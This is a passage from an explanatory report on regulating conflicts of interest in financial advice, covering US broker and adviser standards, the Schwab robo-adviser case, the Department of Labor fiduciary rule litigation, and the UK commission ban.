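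The SEC accepts that a client may consent to a conflict implicitly, for example by staying with an adviser after receiving a brochure that describes it. Advisers need not check that the client understood, but they cannot rely on consent if they knew, or should have known, that the client did not. Such consent seems a weak safeguard, because people in the disclosure experiments often misread a notice or followed advice they distrusted.

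The client and the adviser can agree to limit the service, but the client cannot waive the adviser's fiduciary duty. A contract that says the adviser is not a fiduciary, or that the client accepts all conflicts, is inconsistent with the Act even if the client is a sophisticated institution. Disclosure and consent can stop a conflict from being a breach in itself, but they do not satisfy the separate duty to give advice in the client's best interest.

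An adviser who wants to recommend Fund B must therefore explain the 0.5% payment specifically, obtain the client's consent, and reasonably believe that Fund B serves the client better, considering cost and all other factors. If the funds are otherwise identical, she has no basis for that belief. If Fund B has some real advantage, she can recommend it, but in a continuing relationship she must also review whether it still makes sense.

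### Comparing the three standards

| | Suitability (Rule 2111) | Regulation Best Interest | Advisers Act fiduciary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | When a broker makes a recommendation that Regulation Best Interest does not cover | When a broker makes a recommendation to an individual for personal purposes | Throughout an adviser's relationship with a client |
| Does it continue after the sale? | No, although a later recommendation to hold counts as a new one | No, it applies at the time of each recommendation | Yes, as far as the agreed service extends |
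| Can the adviser earn commission? | Yes | Yes, but not through time-limited incentives to sell particular securities | Yes, with full disclosure and informed consent |
| Does consent cure a conflict? | The rule does not ask for consent to conflicts, and brokers cannot disclaim suitability | No, the other obligations still apply | It can cure the conflict, but not advice against the client's best interest |
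| Who enforces it? | FINRA | The SEC and FINRA | The SEC, with state regulators overseeing smaller advisers |

A stricter duty does not necessarily leave the customer with more money. Suppose an investment adviser recommends Fund A but charges 1% a year for continuing advice. After all charges, the customer's $10,000 grows at 3.8% a year and reaches about $21,080 after 20 years, about $830 less than in Fund B without the adviser. A broker who put her in Fund A for a one-time commission of 3% would leave her with about $24,770.

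The SEC used this kind of comparison to explain why it still allowed commissions. *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the document that adopted the regulation, argues that someone who plans to buy an investment and hold it for years may pay less through a one-time commission than through an annual fee. Customers with little to invest may also have no alternative, because many investment advisers require a minimum balance. An annual fee can cover useful services, such as rebalancing and tax planning, but customers pay for these even if they don't need them. Fees also create conflicts of interest, because an adviser who earns a percentage of the assets gains when a client moves more money into the account, even if the client would do better to leave it in an employer's retirement plan.

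### A real change or a new name for suitability?

The SEC received more than 6,000 comment letters on Regulation Best Interest, and opinion remains divided on how much the regulation changed. Its wording gives some support to the view that it is suitability under a new name. The care obligation repeats the structure of Rule 2111 and largely replaces "suitable" with "in the best interest". That phrase was not new to brokers. FINRA's 2012 guidance on Rule 2111 listed "the obligation to act in a customer's best interests" among the subjects that firms had been asking about. Even before the regulation, a broker who chose Fund B only for its commission arguably risked breaking the suitability rule.

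The proposals that the SEC did not adopt support the same view. In 2018 a majority of its Investor Advisory Committee asked it to call the new standard a fiduciary duty and to require advisers to recommend what they reasonably believed were the best options available to them. The final rule does neither. A duty to choose the best available option would have made it very hard for a broker who could also sell Fund A to recommend Fund B. Under the final rule, the regulator has to argue from the costs and the broker's motives.

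Defenders of the regulation point to its conflict of interest obligation, which has no counterpart in Rule 2111. The SEC stressed that a firm cannot satisfy the regulation through disclosure alone. The obligation also makes some breaches easier to prove. A regulator can act against a firm simply for running a banned sales contest or having no policy for reducing its brokers' incentives, whereas under a suitability standard it generally has to show that a particular recommendation was bad for a particular customer.

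The securities industry tends to see the standards as growing closer. SIFMA's *Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024), from a trade association for securities firms, describes the rules for ordinary investors and the Department of Labor's separate rules for retirement advice as "increasingly converging", though still different enough to be a burden. Some of this convergence came from a change to the fiduciary standard. The SEC's 2018 draft interpretation would have required an investment adviser to "put its client's interest first". SIFMA's asset management group objected that this demanded more than the traditional duty, and the SEC changed the wording. Both standards now forbid advisers to put their own interest ahead of the customer's, but neither formally requires them to put the customer's first.

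The enforcement record partly supports each side. The SEC brought its first case under the regulation in June 2022, against Western International Securities and five of its brokers. It accused them of selling about $13.3 million of risky, hard-to-sell bonds to retirees and other customers without properly understanding the bonds. Rule 2111 already forbade brokers to recommend products they did not understand, so this case could have gone ahead under the old standard.

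A case from October 2024 is closer to the two-fund example. The SEC found that J.P. Morgan Securities had recommended certain mutual funds to customers when much cheaper exchange-traded funds with the same portfolios were available. The firm repaid about $15 million, and the SEC imposed no penalty because the firm had reported the problem and cooperated. Such a mutual fund could easily have been suitable, but the SEC objected because a cheaper version existed. This suggests that the regulation can apply to a broker who recommends Fund B when Fund A is available, though one settlement is limited evidence of how often regulators will use it that way.

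The regulation clearly changed what firms must do about their brokers' incentives, but its effect on what customers buy is much less certain. That effect is hard to measure from sales data because brokers across the country had to comply from the same day in June 2020, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and the pandemic was disrupting markets at the time. Investors had also been moving into cheaper funds for years, so a fall in the average charge after 2020 could reflect the regulation or continue the earlier trend.

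### Robo-advisers and the Schwab case

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, use software to manage portfolios. A client typically answers questions about goals and risk, and the software divides the money among funds and rebalances it over time. The SEC's 2019 interpretation applies in full to these services, so the firm owes the client the same duties of care and loyalty as an adviser who meets clients in person.

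Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, offered such a service, called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The software kept part of every portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between what it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022), portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of their value in cash from March 2015 to November 2018.

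The cash allocation could cost the client as much as a charge, but it did not look like one because holding some cash can be sensible. If the invested part of a portfolio earns four percentage points more than the cash, a 20% cash holding costs the client 0.8% of the portfolio a year. This equals the difference in charges between Fund A and Fund B, but it would not appear on any list of fees.

The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) announced charges against three Schwab companies over what they had told clients. Schwab had said the cash level came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". But its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted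 to make".

The companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was their gains plus interest, and $135 million was a penalty. If $52 million is roughly what Schwab earned from the practice, it paid about 3.6 times its gain. A firm that knew this in advance would still expect to profit from hiding the conflict if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 28%. Detection may be more likely with software than with a human adviser, since the firm makes one decision for thousands of accounts and tends to leave a record of it.

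The settlement required an independent consultant to review the service's disclosures, advertising and marketing, but it did not require Charles Schwab to stop earning money from clients' cash. In a 2022 notice, Schwab told prospective clients that it earned income from the cash allocation, and that the allocation lowers overall performance when riskier assets do better than cash. Schwab could keep this conflict of interest as long as clients knew about it and the portfolios were in their best interest.

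### The 2023 proposal on predictive technology

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter approach to software in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate certain conflicts in their technology or neutralise their effect, not just disclose them. The proposal cited the Schwab case as an example of the harm it was meant to prevent.

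SEC chair Gary Gensler outlined the procedure in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. A firm would first look for conflicts in any technology it used to interact with investors. A conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account. The firm would then identify which conflicts placed its interests ahead of investors', eliminate or neutralise those, and keep records of what it had done.

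If a broker's chatbot ranked funds by cost, past returns and the revenue each brings to the firm, using revenue would be a conflict of interest. If revenue moved Fund B above Fund A, the firm would have to remove it from the ranking or otherwise stop it from changing the result in the firm's favour. Adding a label that says Fund B pays the firm would not be enough.

The SEC gave two main reasons for treating software differently. The first was that a biased algorithm can send the same bad advice to all of a firm's customers through its chatbot, phone notifications and automated portfolios, while a biased human adviser affects only his own clients. The second was that bias can arise without anyone intending it. For example, a system might favour the firm's own funds because it uses up-to-date costs for them and old, higher costs for identical funds from competitors. The proposal also covered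 design features that prompt people to trade, whether or not they amount to a recommendation.

Two SEC commissioners objected strongly. One of them, Hester Peirce (2023), argued in *Through the Looking Glass* that the proposal abandoned a basic principle of US securities law, that informed investors can think for themselves. She also asked why the SEC had singled out these technologies when earlier ones had also helped firms reach large audiences quickly. According to the proposal, new software differs because it can adapt its prompts to each investor's habits, which makes disclosure less effective. The experiments on disclosure lend some support to this view, but they did not test the kind of software the SEC had in mind.

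The proposal's breadth was a bigger weakness. It covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and the SEC acknowledged that this could include a spreadsheet. In *Statement on the Proposals* (2023), Uyeda complained that firms would have to document why even a desktop calculator posed no conflict. The SEC estimated that a firm with simple technology would need 25 hours at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, compared with 350 and 175 hours for a firm with complex technology. Peirce doubted these figures and expected small firms to give up useful tools.

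She also raised a problem that applies to large AI models. A system may use thousands of factors, and a firm may not be able to tell whether one of them tilts the results in its favour. The SEC suggested that firms could build in ways of explaining the system's output, and accepted that some might have to stop using systems they could not explain. A firm could also test whether otherwise identical funds rank higher when they pay more. Such a test could find a preference for Fund B without explaining how the model produced it, but it might miss biases that appear only with unusual customers.

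Uyeda argued that the proposal largely duplicated Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty. He thought that if the SEC was worried about broker interactions that fell short of a recommendation, it should have written a narrower rule for them. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Proposal on Predictive Data Analytics Lacks Statutory Authorization*, argued that Congress had not authorised such a rule. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to the compliance burden and later welcomed the proposal's withdrawal, as 401(k) Specialist reported in *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

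The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration. In a notice also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it announced that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would need to issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

Brokers and investment advisers that use AI therefore remain under the 2019 standards. A robo-adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, and a broker whose chatbot recommends Fund B must comply with Regulation Best Interest. But Regulation Best Interest does not apply if a broker's app prompts customers to trade more often without recommending a security or strategy.

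## The fight over a fiduciary rule for US retirement advice

Advice about retirement savings also falls under a separate US law, which the Department of Labor administers. This law is stricter than Regulation Best Interest about commissions, which a fiduciary generally needs an exemption to accept. But many people who give retirement advice do not count as fiduciaries under it. Since 2010 the department has tried three times to include most brokers and insurance agents. All three attempts failed, and its 1975 definition of a fiduciary is back in force.

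### Why retirement savings have their own law

Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974, after some companies had failed to pay the pensions they had promised their workers. According to the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2024), most retirement money at the time was in pension funds that large employers and professional managers controlled. Workers had little say in how the managers invested it, so Congress placed legal duties on the people who handled or advised on the money.

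Title I of the Act covers plans that employers and unions sponsor. These now include 401(k) plans, in which workers usually choose their own investments from a menu. Fiduciaries of Title I plans owe duties of loyalty and prudence, and both the department and the workers can sue them. Title II covers individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which savers open for themselves with a bank, broker or insurer. Congress did not impose those duties on IRA fiduciaries, and it gave savers no right to sue them under the Act.

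Both titles forbid certain transactions that involve a conflict of interest. For example, a fiduciary may not accept a commission from a fund company for putting a saver's money into its fund. For IRAs, the only penalty under the Act is a tax on the forbidden transaction. The department can grant exemptions and attach conditions to them, but only if each exemption is workable, serves savers' interests and protects their rights.

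### The five-part test

Under both titles, anyone who "renders investment advice for a fee or other compensation, direct or indirect" is a fiduciary. This could describe almost any broker, but the department's 1975 regulation narrowed it considerably. Sidley's *Out With the New, In With the Old* (2026), an update from a law firm, sets out the regulation's five conditions. An adviser is a fiduciary only if all of them hold:

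1. The adviser values investments for the client or recommends buying or selling them.
2. The adviser does this regularly.
3. The adviser and the client have an agreement or understanding about the advice.
4. Under that understanding, the advice will be a primary basis for the client's investment decisions.
5. The advice is tailored to the client's needs.

Suppose the customer's $10,000 is in Fund A, inside her former employer's 401(k) plan. She visits a broker for the first time. He goes through her finances and recommends that she move the money to an IRA (a rollover) and buy Fund B. The broker's advice meets the first and fifth conditions and perhaps the third and fourth, but he has never advised her before, so it fails the second. He is not a fiduciary under ERISA and can take the 0.5% commission without an exemption.

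Regulation Best Interest would still apply to this broker, but not to an insurance agent who persuaded the same client to buy a fixed indexed annuity, an insurance contract whose returns depend on a market index. This is because federal law generally leaves these products to state insurance regulators.

One-time advice mattered less in 1975, when IRAs were new and 401(k) plans did not exist. By 2016, the Department of Labor expected rollovers and similar transactions to involve trillions of dollars over the next five years. A rollover is one of the largest financial decisions many savers make.

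### The 2016 rule and its contract

The department proposed a much broader definition of a fiduciary in April 2015 and adopted it a year later. Jones (2018) describes the rule in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*, the court opinion that eventually struck it down. Advisers became fiduciaries if they received any payment in connection with a recommendation to a particular person about that person's retirement investments. The rule dropped the earlier requirements that advisers give advice regularly and that the advice be a primary basis for the client's decisions.

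A broker who only carried out a customer's order was still not a fiduciary. The rule also excluded certain sales to workplace plans with more than $50 million in assets, on the theory that their managers can recognize a sales pitch. But it covered nearly all brokers and insurance agents who made recommendations to ordinary savers, and their commissions became prohibited transactions unless an exemption applied.

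The most important exemption required a contract with the client. The firm had to state that it was a fiduciary, promise loyalty and prudence, charge no more than reasonable compensation and avoid misleading statements. The contract could not cap damages in advance or make clients give up the right to join a class-action lawsuit.

This would have let IRA savers enforce the duty themselves. In the formula from the first section, it raises pD, the expected penalty for steering. Suppose a customer steered into Fund B can recover her $3,630 loss, and legal costs bring the adviser's total bill (D) to $5,000. The adviser gained $321 by steering her, so steering is no longer profitable once the chance of being caught (p) exceeds 321/5,000, or about 6.4%. If he only had to hand back his commission, that threshold would be 22%.

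Class actions make such a penalty more realistic. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $3,630 loss, but 1,000 customers with the same loss have a combined claim worth $3.63 million.

### Evidence on savers' losses and access to advice

In February 2015 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that conflicted advice cost savers about $17 billion a year. It based this on estimates that such advice lowers returns by about one percentage point a year and that savers held about $1.7 trillion of IRA money in products whose sellers typically make conflicted payments. For the customer with $10,000, earning one point less than Fund A would cost about $4,460 over 20 years.

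Critics, many of them from the investment industry, objected to how the council reached the one-point figure. The council relied heavily on studies comparing mutual funds that brokers sell with funds that investors buy directly, and applied the result to other products, including annuities. People who buy directly may pay for advice separately or not need it, so part of the difference between the funds may be the price of advice. The council also did not account for any benefits brokers provide, such as persuading people to save more or not to sell in a crash.

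These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. But the rule did not have to prevent most of the estimated losses to justify its compliance cost. The department's main estimate of that cost was $16.1 billion over ten years, and its highest was $31.5 billion. Preventing a tenth of the estimated $17 billion in annual losses would have covered the main estimate. The harder objection is that some savers might lose access to advice altogether.

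A study by the consulting firm Deloitte supported this objection. SIFMA paid for the study, which surveyed 21 of its member firms in 2017. Just over half said they had limited or stopped giving brokerage advice on retirement accounts, affecting about 10.2 million accounts holding $900 billion. The firms had an interest in the result. Some of the affected customers could also switch to accounts with an annual fee, so the number of people left with no advice was probably smaller than 10.2 million.

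The appeals court also accepted that the rule had reduced access to retirement advice. MetLife, AIG and Merrill Lynch had left parts of the market, and Edward Jones and State Farm had restricted what they sold to retirement savers. Small accounts were the most vulnerable because they generate little commission. A $10,000 investment in Fund B brings in only $50 in the first year, too little to cover many hours of paperwork.

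*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) later examined sales of variable annuities, insurance contracts whose value depends on the investments the buyer chooses. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

After the department proposed its rule in 2015, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Insurers offered relatively more low-expense products, and sales became more sensitive to cost. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall, even under conservative assumptions. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that total sales of variable annuities also fell, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later.

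The drop in total sales is hard to interpret because some people may have avoided a poor product, while others may have lost an adviser who would have helped them. The comparison over time also cannot fully separate the proposal's effects from those of other changes in the market. It does show that firms reacted before the rule took effect, presumably because they expected to have to comply.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses a better comparison group. It compares sales of deferred annuities, which savers buy now for income later, between states where brokers owe a fiduciary duty under common law and states where they don't. According to Investment Executive, the data covers every transaction in one large company's annuities from 2008 to 2015. Retirement Income Journal's *Do fiduciary rules work or do they backfire* explains that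 the study also compares ordinary brokers' sales with those of people who are also registered as investment advisers. Registered advisers owe a fiduciary duty in every state, so including them helps separate the effect of the duty from other differences between states.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues report that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year without reducing sales volume. If Fund B returned 4.25% after charges instead of 4%, the customer would have about $1,080 more after 20 years. This is just under a third of what she loses by holding Fund B instead of Fund A.

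The effect on the number of sellers depends on how the duty works. If it mainly adds fixed costs, such as compliance staff, it can drive out firms whether their advice is good or bad. If it makes poor advice more expensive to give, for example through lawsuits, firms have a reason to stay and improve. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that both effects matter. Some affected firms may therefore leave the market, but steady sales suggest that customers could still buy from those that remained. In the study's simulations, advice keeps improving as the duty becomes stricter.

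These results are good evidence that a fiduciary duty changes what advisers recommend. They are weaker evidence about access under the 2016 rule, because the state-law duties did not include the rule's contract requirement or its ban on class-action waivers, and the study covers only one company's annuities. Banning commission outright could affect access more, as the UK's experience suggests.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

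Business groups challenged the 2016 rule in court. A district judge in Texas rejected all their arguments, but in March 2018 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the entire rule by two votes to one. The case was mainly about what Congress had allowed the department to do, so evidence about investors' losses carried little weight.

Jones, writing for the majority, held that Congress had used the word "fiduciary" in its traditional common-law sense, which requires a special relationship of trust and confidence with the client, beyond the ordinary relationship between a buyer and a seller. She gave the example of a broker who tells an IRA owner that the client will love the return on a stock, then earns a commission when the client buys it. Under the 2016 rule, this one sale made the broker a fiduciary.

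Her second argument concerned the phrase "investment advice for a fee". A broker who gives advice but makes no sale earns nothing, so in her view the commission pays for the sale, not the advice. Congress had already distinguished the two jobs in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their business and who receive no special payment for it.

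She also thought the exclusion for large plans undermined the department's case. If a sales pitch to a plan with $60 million is not fiduciary advice, it is hard to see how the same words become fiduciary advice when the listener has less money. The department's practical answer was that ordinary savers are less able to recognise a pitch, but the Act's definition does not depend on the client's wealth.

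Finally, Jones objected to the contract. To qualify for the department's exemption, IRA fiduciaries had to accept duties of loyalty and prudence and give savers the right to sue, though Congress had required neither. In 2010 Congress had also authorised the SEC to set a new standard for brokers and said that earning commission would not by itself violate it. She took this as a sign that Congress did not expect the Department of Labor to regulate the same brokers more strictly.

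Chief Judge Carl Stewart dissented, arguing that a recommendation to buy an investment is investment advice in the ordinary sense, and that "direct or indirect" compensation easily covers commissions. The 1940 Act explicitly exempts brokers, but ERISA does not, which suggests that Congress did not want an exemption there. He also thought the majority had made the advice part of the definition nearly redundant, since other parts already cover people who manage or administer a plan.

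On the contract, Stewart pointed out that the Act lets the department grant "conditional or unconditional" exemptions and does not say what the conditions may be. Clients would have sued under state contract law, so he did not think the department had created a new federal right to sue. Firms could still earn commissions if they accepted the conditions.

Stewart's reading of the definition seems at least as natural as the majority's. The majority's objection to the contract is stronger, because the department was using its exemption power to reproduce most of Title I for accounts that Congress had placed under Title II. A narrower rule without the contract would have avoided this problem but left IRA savers with no new way to enforce the duty.

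The UK Supreme Court later drew a similar line between sellers and fiduciaries in the car finance case. But it can be harder to see that a broker is selling something than that a car dealer is, since the broker may have "financial advisor" on his business card. Jones accepted that an agency with the proper authority could write a rule for salespeople who present themselves as trusted advisers.

### The narrower rule of 2024

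After the decision, the department went back to the five-part test but tried to interpret it more broadly. In guidance published with a new exemption in 2020, it said that a first recommendation could count as regular advice if the adviser expected to keep advising the saver. A broker who recommended a rollover and planned to manage the new IRA could then be a fiduciary from the first meeting. Groom Law Group (2026) notes that this reversed a 2005 letter in which the department had said that recommending a rollover was generally not investment advice under the test.

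Two courts found the new interpretation inconsistent with the 1975 regulation. One of them, a federal court in northern Texas, cancelled the relevant part of the interpretation in July 2025. But according to *Texas district court vacates DOL fiduciary rule*, a note by the pension consultancy October Three, this court also held that ERISA itself does not require more than one instance of advice. On that view, one-time advice escapes fiduciary duty only because of the department's own regulation, which the department can rewrite.

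The department had already tried to rewrite it with the Retirement Security Rule of April 2024. Under that rule, advisers became fiduciaries if they said they were acting as fiduciaries. They also became fiduciaries if they regularly made professional investment recommendations as part of their business and a reasonable investor would believe that the recommendation in question took account of her circumstances, applied expert judgment to them, and could be relied on as being in her best interest.

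This definition was narrower than the one from 2016. It excluded general investment education and any sales pitch that a reasonable investor would not mistake for trusted advice. The department also dropped the contract requirement from 2016 and based its exemption conditions largely on the SEC's 2019 standards. Much of the rule's practical effect would have been on advice those standards did not cover, such as recommendations to buy fixed indexed annuities or real estate and advice to small employers choosing investments for their workers' plans.

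Insurance groups sued in two Texas courts. PLANADVISER's *Judge Stays DOL's Retirement Security Rule* reports that they argued the new rule was too similar to the one the Fifth Circuit had struck down, while the department said it had taken the earlier ruling into account. Judge Jeremy Kernodle suspended the definition on 25 July 2024, two months before it was due to take effect. The second court suspended the whole package a day later for largely the same reasons.

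According to October Three's *Texas district court grants stay of DOL fiduciary rule*, Kernodle's main objection was that the rule still covered people with no relationship of trust and confidence. The 1975 test requires regular advice to the particular client, whereas the 2024 rule required only that the adviser be in the business of giving advice. A broker who arranges one rollover each for 500 strangers meets the 2024 requirement but not the 1975 one. Kernodle also repeated two objections from 2018: that a commission on a sale is not a fee for advice, and that the department had extended duties from workplace plans to IRAs.

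The department's legal position had weakened. A month before the suspensions, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Stewart had relied on this practice in his dissent. The department now had to persuade judges that its interpretation was the best one, in courts already bound by the Fifth Circuit's 2018 decision.

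The department appealed, but after a change of administration it asked the Fifth Circuit on 24 November 2025 to dismiss the appeal, according to InvestmentNews' *Trump's DOL moves to drop defense of Biden's 401(k) fiduciary rule* (2025). ThinkAdvisor's *Trump DOL to Abandon Fiduciary Rule Defense* (2025) reports that the department planned at the time to issue a new fiduciary rule in May 2026.

Kernodle's one-page *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) cancelled the 2024 definition on 12 March, and the department did not oppose it. The other Texas court followed on 17 March and also cancelled the related exemptions (InvestmentNews, *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups*, 2026). No appeals court ruled on whether the narrower definition was lawful.

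The next day the Department of Labor (2026) restored the five-part test. Daniel Aronowitz, the official in charge, said the cancelled rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries "when there was not a relationship of trust and confidence". The department also withdrew its 2020 guidance on interpreting the test. ThinkAdvisor's *Death of 2024 DOL Fiduciary Rule Could Affect Robo-Advice* (2026) points out that the withdrawal may also affect automated advice, because the guidance had a section on robo-advisers.

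The department said in March that it had no current plans for another rule on investment advice, and it does not appear to have proposed one since. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in its July update *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026), interprets this as a decision to leave one-time recommendations to existing rules such as Regulation Best Interest. In November 2026 the department proposed a rule on environmental and social investing (Almazora, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, 2026). That rule concerns how fiduciaries choose investments for workplace plans and would not change who counts as a fiduciary.

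### Deciding who owes the duty

The three definitions often give different answers about the same adviser:

| What the adviser does | 1975 test | 2016 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out an order without recommending anything | Not a fiduciary | Not a fiduciary | Not a fiduciary |
| Praises a stock to an IRA owner without asking about her finances, and earns commission when she buys it | Not a fiduciary | Fiduciary | Probably not a fiduciary |
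| Reviews a new customer's finances and recommends a rollover, once | Usually not a fiduciary | Fiduciary | Fiduciary, if she could reasonably rely on the advice as being in her best interest |
| Gives tailored advice every quarter, which both sides expect to guide the client's decisions | Fiduciary | Fiduciary | Fiduciary |

The 1975 test is the easiest to avoid, because a firm can advise each customer only once or write in its paperwork that customers should not treat its advice as a primary basis for their decisions. The 2016 definition closed these gaps but covered so many ordinary sales that the department needed exemptions to keep the industry running, and Jones took this as evidence that the definition was wrong. The 2024 version came closest to what savers would expect, but advisers could not always know in advance how a court would judge a particular conversation.

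This uncertainty weakens deterrence. If the broker who recommends Fund B has only an even chance of counting as a fiduciary, the expected penalty halves. Steering is then profitable unless his chance of being caught exceeds about 12.8%, compared with 6.4% if he is certainly a fiduciary. If he is clearly outside the definition, no penalty for breaching the duty will deter him, however large.

An AI assistant would be hard to classify under any of these definitions. A user who asks it once whether to roll over her 401(k) is in the same position as the broker's new customer. If she asks about her savings every week, she gets advice more regularly than most brokers' clients do, but the deployer could say in its terms of use that she should not rely on it. A sponsor's payment to the deployer could be indirect compensation for advice under Stewart's reading, but under Jones's the sponsor is paying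 for a sale, and the deployer would owe the user nothing under ERISA.

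## The UK ban on commissions for financial advisers

The United Kingdom chose the strictest of the four remedies and banned commission. Since 31 December 2012, advisers who recommend investments to ordinary UK customers have had to charge the customer for the advice instead of taking commission from the product provider. The ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, began in 2006. The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has since published two evaluations. Advisers' bias toward high-commission products fell, but it is much harder to tell whether customers pay less overall or whether people with modest savings lost access to advice.

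Before the ban, providers had to win over advisers as well as customers. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), by the European consumer federation BEUC, cites a 2009 study for the FSA which found that UK providers had competed mainly by offering higher commission. Under those conditions, the provider of Fund B could raise both its annual charge and its commission by 0.1% and sell more of the fund, even though the higher charge made it worse for customers.

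### What changed at the end of 2012

The main rules are in the FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2010). Each advice firm has to set its own charges and agree them with the client in advance, whereas under the old system the product provider decided how much the adviser earned. The client can pay directly or ask the provider to deduct the charge from the investment, so she doesn't need separate cash to pay for advice.

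The FSA also tried to close loopholes. A firm cannot accept commission even if it plans to pass the money on to the client, and it cannot take benefits in kind. Its charges should reflect the service it provides, so it cannot charge 3% for arranging one fund and 1% for arranging a similar one. Providers cannot pay an adviser's whole charge up front at a discount and recover it from the client's investment over several years, because the terms of such an advance could bias the advice. A firm that takes an ongoing charge generally has to provide an ongoing service, which the client can cancel.

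The minimum qualification for advisers also rose from level 3 to level 4 on the national scale, roughly from the end of school to the first year of university.

The third change was to label advisers as "independent" or "restricted". An independent adviser has to consider a broad range of products from across the market. A restricted adviser recommends only certain types of product or certain providers, and has to tell the client so. A bank's adviser who sells only the bank's own funds is restricted, and the commission ban does not affect the profit that the bank makes on those funds. In 2019, 13% of advice firms were restricted, but they earned almost 40% of the revenue from adviser charges.

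### What the ban left out

The ban covers personal recommendations of investments to individual customers. Much of the surrounding market stayed outside it:

| Sale | Commission after 2012 |
|---|---|
| New advice on investment funds, personal pensions and similar products | Banned |
| An individual's purchase of the same products without advice | Allowed |
| "Basic advice", a simplified service for certain low-cost products | Allowed |
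| Life, critical illness and income protection insurance | Allowed |
| Mortgages | Allowed |
| Investments bought before the ban | Trail commission can continue, but not on money added after new advice |

The FSA thought commission was not the main problem in protection insurance, so it proposed disclosure there instead of the new charging rules. It saw no case for applying those rules to mortgages either. Firms had an incentive to relabel advised sales as sales without advice, which could still earn commission. A firm could recommend a fund to a customer, then have a sister company carry out the purchase as a sale without advice and collect the commission. The FSA wrote rules against this arrangement and promised to watch for others.

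The ban left a larger gap for older investments. The FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2012), a follow-up to the main rules, gives the example of a client who has £10,000 in a fund and adds another £10,000 after new advice. The adviser keeps the trail commission on the first £10,000 but must charge the client openly for advice on the second.

Suppose the customer in the two-fund example bought Fund B in 2011. Her adviser receives 0.5% a year for as long as she keeps it, and would lose that income if she followed a recommendation to switch to Fund A. The FSA recognised this danger and said it would act against firms that told clients to keep expensive products for the sake of the commission. A customer who changed advisers could also pay twice, because the old adviser would still receive trail commission while she paid the new one a fee. A consumer panel and one insurer suggested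 requiring advisers to remind clients about trail commission. The FSA declined to add a specific rule and relied on its general requirement that firms communicate fairly.

### The 2014 and 2020 evaluations

The first official evaluation was the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), which drew on work by the consultancy Europe Economics. It found that sales of products that had paid high commission fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The growth of online investment platforms explains some of this shift, but it does not fully explain why sales changed abruptly around the date of the ban. That abrupt change is the best evidence in either evaluation that the ban changed what advisers recommended.

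Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commission, and some may have fallen further. Adviser charges probably rose, at least for some customers. The consultants could not tell whether the two changes cancelled out. If Fund B's charge drops from 1.0% to 0.5% because it no longer pays commission, and the adviser starts charging 0.5% a year, the customer pays the same total as before. Her adviser no longer has a reason to prefer Fund B, but she saves money only if he recommends something cheaper or she decides his advice is not worth 0.5% and stops paying for it.

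The second official evaluation, the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), also covered a later review of the advice market. It used data from before the pandemic:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who had received regulated advice in the past year | 6% (2017) | 8% (2020) |
| Advisers | about 35,000 (2012) | about 36,400 (2019) |
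| Commission as a share of advice firms' revenue from retail investments | 56% (2013) | 16% (2019) |
| Advised customers who were highly satisfied with the advice | 48% (2017) | 56% (2020) |
| New complaints about advisers to the Financial Ombudsman | 2,197 (2016/17) | 1,635 (2019/20) |

These figures are encouraging, but most of them are weak evidence of the ban's effects. Both surveys of how many people receive advice took place years after the ban began, so the rise from 6% to 8% doesn't show whether the ban increased or reduced that number. The count of advisers starts in 2012, but some banks and advisers had already left the market by then in anticipation of the rules. The count also doesn't show whether advisers were still serving the same kinds of customer.

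The ban's effect on the quality of advice is also hard to measure. In 2016 the FCA reviewed a sample of recommendations and judged 93.1% of them suitable, but the evaluation gives no comparable figure from before the ban. Even with one, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the higher qualifications introduced at the same time. The FSA had expected customers to keep their products for longer once advisers stopped earning commission on each new sale. Data from large insurers showed little change, except in pensions, which a separate reform had disrupted.

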